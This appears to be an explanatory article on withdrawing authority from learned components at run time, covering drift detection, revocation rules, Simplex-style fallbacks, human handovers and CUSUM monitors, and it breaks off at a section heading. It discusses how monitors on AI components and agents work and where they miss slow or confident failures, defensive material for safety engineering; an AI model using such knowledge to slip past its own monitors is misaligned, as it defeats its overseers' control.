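# Withdrawing trust from learned components at run time: detecting changed conditions, cutting permissions, falling back and restoring

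## What it means to withdraw trust from a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Many have the authority to act, for example by steering vehicles, choosing which disk serves a request, raising alarms about hospital patients or, in software agents built on language models, running commands and calling other programs. Withdrawing trust from one at run time means restricting what it may do while the rest of the system keeps working, usually because conditions have changed and nobody can be sure it still performs as it did in testing. Something simpler does the job in the meantime, and the learned component regains its authority only if it passes a new check.

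### A small case: predicting slow disk reads

Solid-state drives are usually fast, but they occasionally do internal maintenance, such as clearing out old data, and reads that arrive during it have to wait. *LinnOS* (Hao, Toksoz and colleagues, 2020) describes a modified Linux that helps applications avoid these delays when storage keeps several copies of the same data. Before a read goes to a drive, a small neural network predicts whether it will be fast or slow. Its inputs are the number of requests now waiting, how long the last four completed requests took, and how many were waiting when each of those four arrived. The kernel (the core of the operating system) submits the read if the prediction is "fast"; otherwise it rejects the read and the application tries another copy.

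The serious mistake is a false submit, Hao and colleagues' term for when the network predicts that a read will be fast, the kernel submits it, and it turns out slow. By then the read is stuck in the drive. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a safeguard against this, written in a few lines. A monitor checks the false-submit rate once a second and acts only if it is above 5%. It then sets a variable called `ml_enabled` to false, and the kernel stops using the network's predictions and returns to the default Linux behaviour. In the run plotted in the paper, average latency after the switch is lower than in the same system without the safeguard. This is thin evidence, and Saxena and colleagues called their experiments preliminary when they presented the work.

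This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The network is the learned component. The default Linux behaviour is the *conservative path*, or fallback, which is the simpler or better-verified way of doing the job. Setting the variable to false is *revocation*, which means taking away some or all of a component's permissions while the system keeps running. A *permission level* is one of an ordered set of grants that determine what the component may do and what resources it may use. A *trust level* is the system's current estimate of how far it can rely on the component. In the disk example, the false-submit rate serves as the trust level, and the only two permission levels are on and off.

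*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) treats estimating an agent's condition and choosing how much authority it should hold in that condition as separate decisions. The distinction is easy to miss when a single threshold links trust to permission, but it matters because the same estimate can justify different permissions when the stakes differ. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security for language-model agents, proposes dividing trust by the riskiness of the action. If the ratio is high, the agent acts alone. If it is intermediate, a person has to confirm the action, and if it is low, the system blocks the action.

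The published disk rule has nothing like that middle setting. Oddly, the original LinnOS did have a milder remedy for the same symptom. Hao and colleagues let the application send a duplicate read to another drive when the original had waited too long, and they shortened the wait if the network's false-submit rate was high: at 6%, the duplicate went out once the wait passed the 94th percentile of latencies and not the usual 95th. (They took the rate from training, so this was a setting and not a live response.)

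The rule also has no condition for *restoration*, which means giving the network its permissions back after a new check. Saxena and colleagues write that a guardrail can disable a learned policy "temporarily", but nothing in the example sets the variable back to true. Adding restoration would take more than one extra line, because a network that makes no predictions produces no false submits, so a low rate after the switch is no evidence of recovery. The kernel would have to keep running the network in the background, without acting on its output, and compare its predictions with what the drives did. This gap is serious because Saxena and colleagues expect violations by learned policies to be fairly common. If they are right, a switch that only turns models off will eventually leave many of them off permanently.

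### How conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it now receives. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution of the input x and the right answer y has changed.

- **Changed inputs.** A program learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs and then meets cartoons. The distribution of inputs, p(x), is different, but the right label for any given picture, p(y|x), is what it always was.
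- **Changed base rates.** A program infers diseases from symptoms, and one disease becomes much more common. Each disease still causes the same symptoms, so p(x|y) holds, while p(y) has moved.
- **A changed relation between input and right answer.** Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks. A translation system that learned one region's word will be wrong elsewhere on exactly the same input, because p(y|x) itself is different.

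*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that real changes often mix these, and that detecting a changed relation typically requires labelled data, meaning inputs for which someone has supplied the right answer. The textbook chapter gives the extreme case, in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat, while the pictures stay the same. The program would then be wrong about every picture it used to get right, and the pictures alone would not reveal the change.

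The disk predictor can have a milder form of this problem. In LinnOS, the threshold for a "slow" read depends on the workload, and Hao and colleagues consider a network trained with a threshold of 5 milliseconds when the best threshold has since moved to 3. The network keeps accepting reads that take 3 to 5 milliseconds, even though another drive could have served them sooner. A monitor that still counted errors using the old threshold would record none of these reads as false submits.

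The speed of a change matters as much as its kind. In the drift-detection framework, a shift is sudden if its start and end coincide, and gradual if a stretch of data lies between them. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, illustrates the difference with fraud detection. A policy change can set off a wave of new fraud tactics overnight, or fraudsters can adapt over months while the model's performance slowly declines. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also lists recurrent drift, in which an old pattern reappears after a while. This is one practical reason to keep a suspended component.

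A safeguard designed for sudden failure can be nearly useless against a slow one. Shihab and colleagues study a rule that cuts an agent's permission level at once if its readiness score drops by more than 0.10 from one interval to the next. In 100 simulated runs with a sudden decline, the agent held more authority than its score supported for an average of 0.8 intervals out of the 20 in the decline period. When they spread the same decline over 5 to 20 intervals, the average rose to between 15.9 and 18.9, because hardly any single drop was large enough to trigger the cut. A comparison rule that waited for three low scores in a row did better on the slow decline, at about 10 intervals. The data are synthetic and the thresholds hand-set, so the exact numbers mean little outside the simulation, but any rule that reacts only to large drops will miss a decline made up of small ones.

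### Why ordinary error handling misses it

Conventional software usually fails by crashing, timing out or returning an error code, which the surrounding code can detect and react to. A learned component outside its training conditions typically still returns an answer of the right type, in the right range and on time, even if the answer is wrong.

LinnOS shows that a learned component can fail without any sign of an error. Its network has two output neurons and the kernel takes the larger, so the result is "fast" or "slow" whatever the input was. The kernel also writes any latency above 9,999 microseconds as 9999, so a drive in a state absent from the training data still produces a valid input. Range checks catch some failures, such as a memory manager trying to hand out more memory than the machine has, but they cannot catch a wrong answer that falls within the allowed range.

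Saxena and colleagues doubt that engineers can prove before deployment that a learned component of an operating system will behave correctly. Such a proof needs a model of the surrounding system, which is hard to build for an operating system and is only an approximation, so someone still has to monitor the component's real behaviour. Conventional access control also relies on a decision made in advance. Shi and colleagues observe that it checks an identity once and then attaches a fixed set of privileges to it, assuming that the program will keep behaving as expected. An agent therefore keeps the same privileges after it reads a misleading web page.

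### The cycle

The work of withdrawing and returning trust falls into seven steps. The table sets each beside what the disk guardrail does.

| Step | What happens | In the disk guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a conservative path | Engineers choose and test a simpler way of doing the job | Default Linux behaviour, already in the kernel |
| Detect | A monitor looks for signs that conditions or performance have changed | One check a second |
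| Set the trust level | The system turns those signs into an estimate of reliability | The false-submit rate, above or below 5% |
| Revoke | The system lowers the component's permissions | `ml_enabled` becomes false |
| Run degraded | The conservative path carries the work, often less well | Reads go out without predictions |
| Re-verify | The component faces a new check | Absent |
| Restore | Permissions return, at once or in stages | Absent |

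A fallback has to be designed before an alarm occurs. This is easier in operating systems, where most deployments of a learned policy keep the older one beside it. Saxena and colleagues note that the older policies need so little history that they can often take over immediately. A vehicle moving at speed is not guaranteed to have a fallback that can take over that quickly.

Trust can be withdrawn in stages. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research for AI systems, describes a loop in which a breach of a hard threshold narrows the actions available to the system, a persistent breach brings in a conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires a person's approval before the system commits to anything.

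### Two errors

Every choice in this cycle trades the risk of leaving authority with a failing component against the risk of taking it from a sound one.

A learned component may fail before its monitor can raise an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports robot tests in which an arm left its safe set within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough observations to raise an alarm. This happened under a 25-newton disturbance in a drawer task and under large rotations in a task with a bowl. A monitor may also measure the wrong quantity. A useless disk predictor that labelled every read "slow" would have no false submits and would pass the 5% check every second. The kernel can't count fast reads wrongly labelled "slow" in live use, because a read that it turns back never reaches the drive and so can't be timed.

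It is just as easy to take authority from a sound component by mistake. This can happen when a monitor treats any change in the data as a failure. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) points out that distribution shift does not always lead to failure, and argues for monitoring the safety property directly, which is less conservative. Statistical noise in the check can also cause this mistake. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a gate that tests new versions of a robot's learned skills on a limited set of trial episodes before admitting them. At the threshold used in the paper, the gate rejects one clean candidate in five.

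The disk guardrail probably has the same problem. In the offline tests of Hao and colleagues, the finished network's false-submit rate ran from 0.7% to 5.7% depending on the drives and the workload, so a 5% limit falls within the range of normal operation. One of their test workloads averages about 200 reads a second. For a rough calculation, suppose the true false-submit rate is 4%, errors are independent, and the kernel counts afresh each second (the published rule doesn't specify the window). Then roughly one check in six would exceed 5% by chance, and since the switch is never reversed, the network would most likely be off within ten seconds. Averaging over a minute would make such false alarms much rarer, but it would also delay the alarm when the network really did fail.

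Where to set the balance depends on how much harm each error does. Hao and colleagues had to make this choice for single reads. In their tests, turning back a read that would have been fast adds about 15 microseconds, while a false submit can add milliseconds, so they trained the network to lean towards "slow". This reduced false submits from between 1.3% and 10.8% to the range above, but increased needless refusals. For whole systems, *Assured autonomy* also considers the delay before detection and the workload of the people who review alarms.

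Sometimes nobody can tell, even afterwards, whether withdrawing trust from a model was the right decision. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital system paused alerts from a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses complained that it was alerting too often. The first COVID-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after the first case across four health systems. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The model may have been failing on a disease that was not in its training data. But the hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a sound model would also have flagged a larger share of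 them. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their results can't show which explanation is correct. They add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short.

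## Choosing and proving a conservative path

A hospital can pause its sepsis alerts at short notice because nurses and doctors are still watching the patients. When a moving car's controller is switched off, something else has to take over within a second or two, at whatever speed and position the car has, and the car's engineers need good reason to believe that the replacement will cope. Control engineers have worked on this problem for about thirty years, and much of what they found also applies to learned components outside vehicles.

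### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the standard design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It has three parts. The *advanced controller* performs well, but nobody has verified it, and in recent systems it is often a neural network. The *baseline controller* is the conservative path. It performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting states. The *decision module* connects one or the other to the motors and brakes, and it needs a proof too. Each control cycle runs as follows:

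1. Sensors measure the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module predicts where that command would take the system.
4. If the baseline controller could still keep the system safe from there, the command goes through. If not, the baseline controller takes over.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. The safety argument depends on the instructor, so it holds however badly the student drives. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers can therefore change the advanced controller without repeating the safety proof.

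A decision module that always chose the baseline controller would be perfectly safe, as Musau and colleagues acknowledge, but it would never use the learned component. The difficulty is keeping the learned component in control for as long as possible, which requires engineers to know how late the baseline controller can still take over safely.

### How late is too late

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the conservative path can still keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which no safety rule has been broken yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not broken a safety rule, but no brakes could stop it in time. A decision module that waits for a violation will therefore switch too late, so it has to switch while the system is still inside the recoverable region.

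Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) whose fallback is to brake at 4 m/s². The braking distance is v²/2a, or 50 m. But the brakes do not come on at once. If it takes 1.5 seconds to detect the problem and switch, the car covers another 30 m first. The system therefore has to withdraw trust from the learned driver while at least 80 m of road ahead is free. With a delay of t seconds, the general formula is

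d = vt + v²/2a

The result is sensitive to every number in it:

| Situation | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Free road needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 30 m | 50 m | 80 m |
| Detection and switching take 3 s | 60 m | 50 m | 110 m |
| The road is slippery and braking falls to 2 m/s² | 30 m | 100 m | 130 m |
| The learned driver accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 32 m | 66 m | 98 m |
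| The car starts at 30 m/s | 45 m | 113 m | 158 m |

A cautious design has to allow for acceleration during the delay, because the suspect component still controls the car and may already be failing. Heavy rain is worse because it can both impair a camera and make the road slippery. If the decision module still used the dry-road figure of 80 m, the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s (50 km/h), even with its fallback working as designed.

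The recoverable region also depends on which fallback the engineers choose. A stronger fallback enlarges the region, so the learned component can stay in control in more situations. For example, a fallback that brakes gently, to spare the car's passengers, needs more room to stop than one that brakes hard, so it has to take over from the learned driver earlier and more often.

### Proof in advance

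In the original Simplex design, engineers establish the recoverable region before the system runs. If the system's dynamics and safety limits are linear, they can derive the baseline controller and the switching rule together by solving a standard optimisation problem. Most real machines are not linear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems, and that this has kept Simplex from wider use.

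Engineers can still do it case by case. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement 2 m wide. Its advanced controller learned to steer by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Its baseline controller uses an established geometric method that steers towards a point further along the path and slows down for bends and obstacles.

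Jäger and colleagues' recoverable region contains the states from which the baseline brings the robot back to its path without breaking the 1 m limit. The limit is needed because a robot can go off the kerb and still return to its path. To find the region, they simulated the baseline from many starting positions and headings and recorded how far the robot strayed each time. In operation, the decision module predicts one control step ahead and switches to the baseline if that step would take the robot out of the region. In simulation, the combined controller kept the robot safe and performed about as well as existing methods. Jäger and colleagues describe their field tests as preliminary.

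This robot moves at no more than 1 m/s and has one safety rule and three state variables (two for position and one for heading). Nobody has an equivalent proof for a car in city traffic, but the most recent proposals still depend on one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer with a verified safe controller for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. Those models help with perception and planning but don't control the system directly. The paper is a research agenda, so it shows that researchers still propose this architecture in October 2026, but it doesn't show that anyone has built the verified controller for a system of that size.

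### Checking each plan as it comes

Mehmood and colleagues found a way to do without the proven baseline controller. Their idea was to check each plan that the baseline controller produces and leave the controller itself unverified. It can be a neural network, and it can be wrong. At every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere the system can safely remain, for example parked at the roadside.
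3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe from start to finish, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or if the answer comes too late, the module discards it and continues with the plan it stored earlier.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan in store, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow, whatever the two controllers produce. But the proof depends on an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings. If wind or sensor noise makes the outcome uncertain, the module has to compute every state the system might reach instead of simulating a single path.

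A second theorem gives three conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full control: each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real components will not fully meet these conditions, but a poor baseline controller then causes more interruptions and no extra collisions. This is a much better failure than in the original Simplex, where a mistake in the baseline controller can cause an accident.

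Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In the first, twelve robots on the edge of a circle had to cross to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot still reached its target. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed was 1.7.

The second used F-16 aircraft flying towards each other. The baseline controller consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that researchers have mostly analysed with two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the decision module checked every plan against a limit of 1,500 feet, the smallest gap was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the checked version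 kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Four aircraft were safe either way, but the check made the system less intrusive. The networks alone sent the aircraft on long detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked version let them come as close as 1,600 feet.

We can infer little about real aircraft from a margin of half a foot, because the decision module predicted the flights with the same model that generated them. Computing time is also a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If a plan covers one minute of flight, simulating fifteen aircraft one after another takes about 16 seconds, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. The aircraft would stay safe, since the module falls back on its stored plan when time runs out, but the advanced controller's commands would hardly ever be used. Faster code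 or parallel computing might solve this.

Musau and colleagues ran this kind of check on a physical racing car at one-tenth scale. Their software computes all the positions the car could reach within a short time and switches to the safety controller if any of them overlaps with an obstacle. It assumes that other moving cars will hold their speed and direction. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which drivers in traffic often violate.

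### Planning so that a way out always exists

Everything so far assumes that the decision module knows where the vehicle is. Often the learned component supplies this information by interpreting camera images, and when that component fails, the fallback has to work without the information. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method for this case.

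In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Sinha and colleagues make the controller work out a plan for the job and an escape plan at the same time. The escape plan relies only on simple sensors and must reach a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the learned component. Both plans must begin with the same step, so the vehicle can take that step and still have its escape plan available if the alarm sounds a moment later.

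Planning for the fallback in advance changes how the vehicle behaves even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road, and its fallback was to land. Landing on the road was unacceptable, so the recovery set was the ground on either side. The drone slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had found a plan that would get it to the far side even without its camera. A drone that looked for an escape plan only after its camera had failed came down on the road. A fallback that is assumed to always exist may be unavailable when the system needs it, and the only remedy is to plan for it beforehand.

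The main test simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. Sinha and colleagues had trained it on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In all 20 runs where rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates went wrong immediately and the aircraft left the runway.

The safeguard sets an error limit, here 1.3 m for distance and 7 degrees for heading, and the controller plans for any error within it. A second network scores how unusual each image looks and triggers an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The aircraft then brakes to a stop, which doesn't require the camera. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold using 100 recorded runs under mixed weather, then tested the system on 900 more. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the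 runs in which it braked, it would have failed if it had continued. The other stops were unnecessary, but they still ended the run because the method can't return to normal operation.

For a permitted risk of δ, the guarantee requires more than 1/δ − 1 perception faults in the calibration runs. Otherwise, the alarm has to sound constantly. That means at least 10 recorded faults for a risk of 10%, and 100 for a risk of 1%. No one could collect enough faults to meet commercial aviation's requirement that the worst failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The guarantee also weakens if the weather in service differs from the weather in the calibration runs, even though the fallback was meant to handle such changes.

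### What different fallbacks cost

Outside robotics, engineers rarely prove anything about a fallback. They usually keep the older hand-written rule, as in the disk guardrail. This takes little work, and years of use are reasonable evidence that the rule works. That evidence gets weaker if the rule hardly ever runs while the system around it changes, which is one of Amazon's arguments against fallbacks in distributed services.

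*SmartChoices* (Golovin, Donahue and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google software library that replaces hand-written rules with learned ones and makes such a fallback compulsory. When a program calls the library to choose between options, such as how many threads to use for a flight search, the programmer must name a default option in the call. The library returns the default until the first trained model is ready. If it later detects an error, such as a malformed input or an infinite predicted reward, it returns the default again and alerts the programmer. The default also serves as a baseline, because the library can estimate from its logs how well the program would have done by always choosing it.

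While the fallback runs, the service loses whatever the learned model had gained. In a video delivery network, the model cut the share of requested data that was missing from the cache by 9.1% at peak times. In the flight search, it cut average response time by 25%. A service can easily tolerate losses of this size for a while, but its owners may come to depend on the gains. Golovin and colleagues describe an advertising service where the model reduced the number of ad auctions by 12%, after which the owners let devices request new ads more often. If the default there were to run an auction for every request, the service would now have to run more auctions than before the model was introduced.

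The library's automatic fallback reacts only to errors that the software can recognise, so a valid but bad choice goes through, as it does in the disk predictor. Golovin and colleagues test new models before release and let engineers return to an earlier one with a single command. They say the library is not meant for decisions where one mistake is serious, such as choosing a medical treatment.

Stopping is the simplest fallback for a machine that can stop, and the easiest to prove safe. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing place. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so Mehmood and colleagues have them fly in non-intersecting circles until a person can resolve the problem. Stopping leaves the job unfinished, and a stopped machine may get in the way of others.

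A very different option is to hand control to a stronger model. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested this on simulated robot arms with ten table-top tasks. A small model with 450 million parameters controls the arm, and a simple classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate how likely the attempt is to fail. If the estimate passes a threshold, a model about nine times larger takes over after the current batch of ten movements and stays in control for at least three batches.

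Chen ran 700 attempts with each arrangement, always from the same starting conditions, to identify which attempts the small model would have failed on its own. It failed 646 of them, and the table shows the share of these that each arrangement turned into successes.

| Arrangement | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Larger model takes over when the classifier predicts failure | 10.1% |
| Larger model takes over at random moments | 5.1% |
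| Larger model takes over for the same share of the time, ignoring the classifier | 4.6% |
| Return to an earlier point and try again | 15.5% |
| Larger model in control throughout | 31.9% |

The first three rows suggest that a well-timed handover recovers about twice as many failures as a badly timed one. The true difference may be smaller, because the simulator's results vary between computers, and when Chen resampled from repeated runs, the typical advantage fell from about 5 percentage points to about 2.5. The handovers also spoiled 10 of the 54 attempts that the small model would have completed.

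Retrying did better than calling for help, but this result is hard to interpret because Chen describes the retry arrangement in two ways. The first description has the small model retrying, while the results section says a strong model takes over from the first warning. If the first description is right, adding the second model was not worthwhile in this test. In any case, the larger model completed only 36% of all attempts when it was in control from the start. It performs better than the small one, but nobody has established a set of states from which it reliably succeeds, so it cannot serve as a baseline controller in Simplex. The larger model also adds computing time, since it was active for 38% of the steps.

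### People as the fallback

Many designs end with a person taking over. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that this handover is always safe. The person needs working instruments and time to understand the situation, and the event that caused the handover may have left them with neither.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in July 2012. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

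The ice did weaken the fallback, because the pilots and the flight-control computers lost the same airspeed readings as the autopilot. The computers dropped into a mode without the usual protection against stalling, and the pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. But the ice does not explain everything, because valid readings came back within about a minute and the aircraft was flyable when the autopilot disconnected. In the terms of Simplex, the handover took place inside the recoverable region, and the crew then flew the aircraft out of that region. According to the BEA, they never understood that they were in a stall. A proof about a baseline controller rules out leaving the recoverable region after a handover, but nobody can give such a proof for a person.

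Some of Waymo's driverless cars went wrong in a different way in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 customers and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. The cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

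Here too the triggering event weakened the fallback. The people in it had sound judgement, but there were too few of them because the power cut affected the whole fleet at once. Suppose a team can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receives 5. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute and reaches 100 after five minutes. A team sized for the average number of requests will be too small in such an emergency. As a last resort the cars stood still, which protected them from collisions but blocked streets that other people needed during the emergency.

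An automatic system can also be the fallback for a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him over the radio three times to recover but could not take the controls. Hobbs and colleagues recount how an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system still worked because the force that had knocked out the pilot did not affect its computer.

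## Detecting that conditions have changed

In the Simplex designs, the decision module switches to the fallback when it predicts that the machine is about to leave its recoverable region. Nobody has worked out such a region for most learned components, so operators have to judge from indirect evidence whether a component still works as well as it did in testing. They can look at its inputs, its outputs, or what happens afterwards.

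### Inputs, outputs and results

Inputs give the earliest evidence of change, because a monitor can examine them before the component acts. The runway monitor described above scored each camera image, so the aircraft could brake as soon as rain made the images look unusual. An input monitor also has the large practical advantage of not needing the right answers. But it measures only how familiar the inputs are, so it misses changes in the relation between input and right answer, as when the right answer for cat images changed to "dog" overnight. It also reacts to changes that don't affect the component's performance.

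A monitor can also track the distribution of a model's outputs, such as the share of patients that a sepsis model flags each day, though outputs are available a moment later than inputs. It can also run several versions of the model, trained from different random starting points, and measure how much they disagree. (A language-model agent's outputs include commands and tool calls, which need their own monitors.) Neither tracking outputs nor measuring disagreement reliably catches a model that is confidently wrong. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish two situations that a controller trained by reinforcement learning can face. It may reach a state that was rare in training, and uncertainty in its estimates can then reveal the problem. Or every state may look familiar while the surroundings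 respond differently, as when a car brakes on ice, and its estimates can then stay certain even though they are wrong. Prashant and colleagues therefore score each transition by how well the new state matches what training would predict from the previous one. This delays detection by one step, because the action has to happen first.

Real-world results are the most direct evidence and usually the slowest to arrive. A disk read finishes within milliseconds, but a hospital may need days to establish which patients had sepsis. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that classifiers screening text for harmful content typically do not receive correct labels in real time, so periodic checks may find a decline only after days or weeks. Results can also be missing, as with the reads that the disk predictor rejected.

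Lanotte (2026) points out in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* that a system can have a high overall success rate on a rule of the form "event A must lead to response B" and still systematically fail on the cases the rule exists to protect. Suppose a hospital system handles 1,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are urgent. If it handles 98% of the ordinary alerts correctly and none of the urgent ones, its success rate is still 96%. Counting the urgent alerts separately solves this problem, but with only 20 a day, it takes longer to gather firm evidence.

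### One odd reading or a changed stream

The simplest monitor scores each input by its distance from the training data and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. This method, called out-of-distribution detection, suits situations where a single bad input can do harm. But it is prone to false alarms, because normal operation includes some odd inputs. If the threshold flags the strangest 1% of normal images and a camera takes ten images a second, the monitor will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses moderate changes.

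Another approach is to test whether recent readings, taken together, could plausibly have come from the old distribution. One slightly high reading means nothing, but twenty that are slightly high on average suggest that something has changed. Such a test can detect small changes that no threshold on single readings would catch quickly. It protects against lasting changes but not sudden accidents, because it cannot react to the first bad input.

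### CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and is still one of the most useful stream tests. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed their normal level:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ0 − k)

Here x_t is the latest reading, μ0 is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a limit h. While nothing has changed, the allowance pulls S_t back towards zero, and the max stops it from going below zero. Without the max, a long run of good readings would push S_t far below zero, which could hide a later decline.

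Engineers usually standardise the readings first, so that the normal average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Starting from zero, readings of 1.2, 0.1 and 1.7 take the total to 0.7, then 0.3, then 1.5. If the average shifts up by one standard deviation, the total rises by 0.5 per reading on average, so it should reach 5 after about ten readings.

The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm for CUSUM and for the older Shewhart chart, which judges each reading separately. The figures come from JMP, a maker of statistics software.

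| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. SigmaXL, another software vendor, calculates the same two CUSUM figures for no shift and a shift of one standard deviation, and the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives 465 readings between false alarms. At one reading a minute, that is a false alarm about every eight hours. The figure is for a two-sided chart, which keeps a second total to detect downward shifts. A monitor that only needs to detect rising error rates can leave out the second total, which doubles the time between false alarms.

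The allowance k determines which shifts the chart detects fastest. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides (Bourazas, 2026), recommends setting k to half the shift the engineer wants to detect. A smaller k is better for small shifts but slower for large ones.

The limit h sets the balance between detection delay and false alarms. The published figures above cover only h = 5, so the other rows here use a standard approximation for a two-sided chart with one reading a minute.

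| Limit h | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 8 minutes | about 3 hours |
| 5 | about 10 minutes | about 8 hours |
| 8 | about 16 minutes | about 1 week |
| 10 | about 20 minutes | about 7 weeks |

Doubling h from 5 to 10 doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. That is a very good tradeoff if the component can safely run for another ten minutes, but it is useless for the car in the previous section, which travelled 20 m during each second of delay.

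CUSUM would have improved the disk guardrail. In the earlier example, the 5% check raised a false alarm about every six seconds. A one-sided CUSUM with h = 5 would raise one every 10 to 15 minutes, and it would detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, from 4% to about 5.4%, in about ten seconds. False alarms would still be too frequent for a switch that nobody turns back on. With h = 10, they would be many hours apart, and detection would take about 20 seconds.

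CUSUM also helps detect the slow decline that the rule of Shihab and colleagues missed, since many small drops add up even if none is large. But this works only if the normal level, μ0, stays fixed. If a monitor keeps recalculating μ0 from recent data, the decline gradually becomes part of the normal level. Leong freezes the reference data for this reason, although someone then has to update it after every legitimate change.

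These figures all assume that the readings are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. Real errors often come in bursts, for example while a drive does its maintenance, and a burst can push the total over the limit even though nothing has changed permanently. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, the international standard for these charts treats dependence between readings as a special situation. Before trusting a published figure, engineers should replay recorded normal operation through the monitor and count the alarms.

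### Betting that nothing has changed

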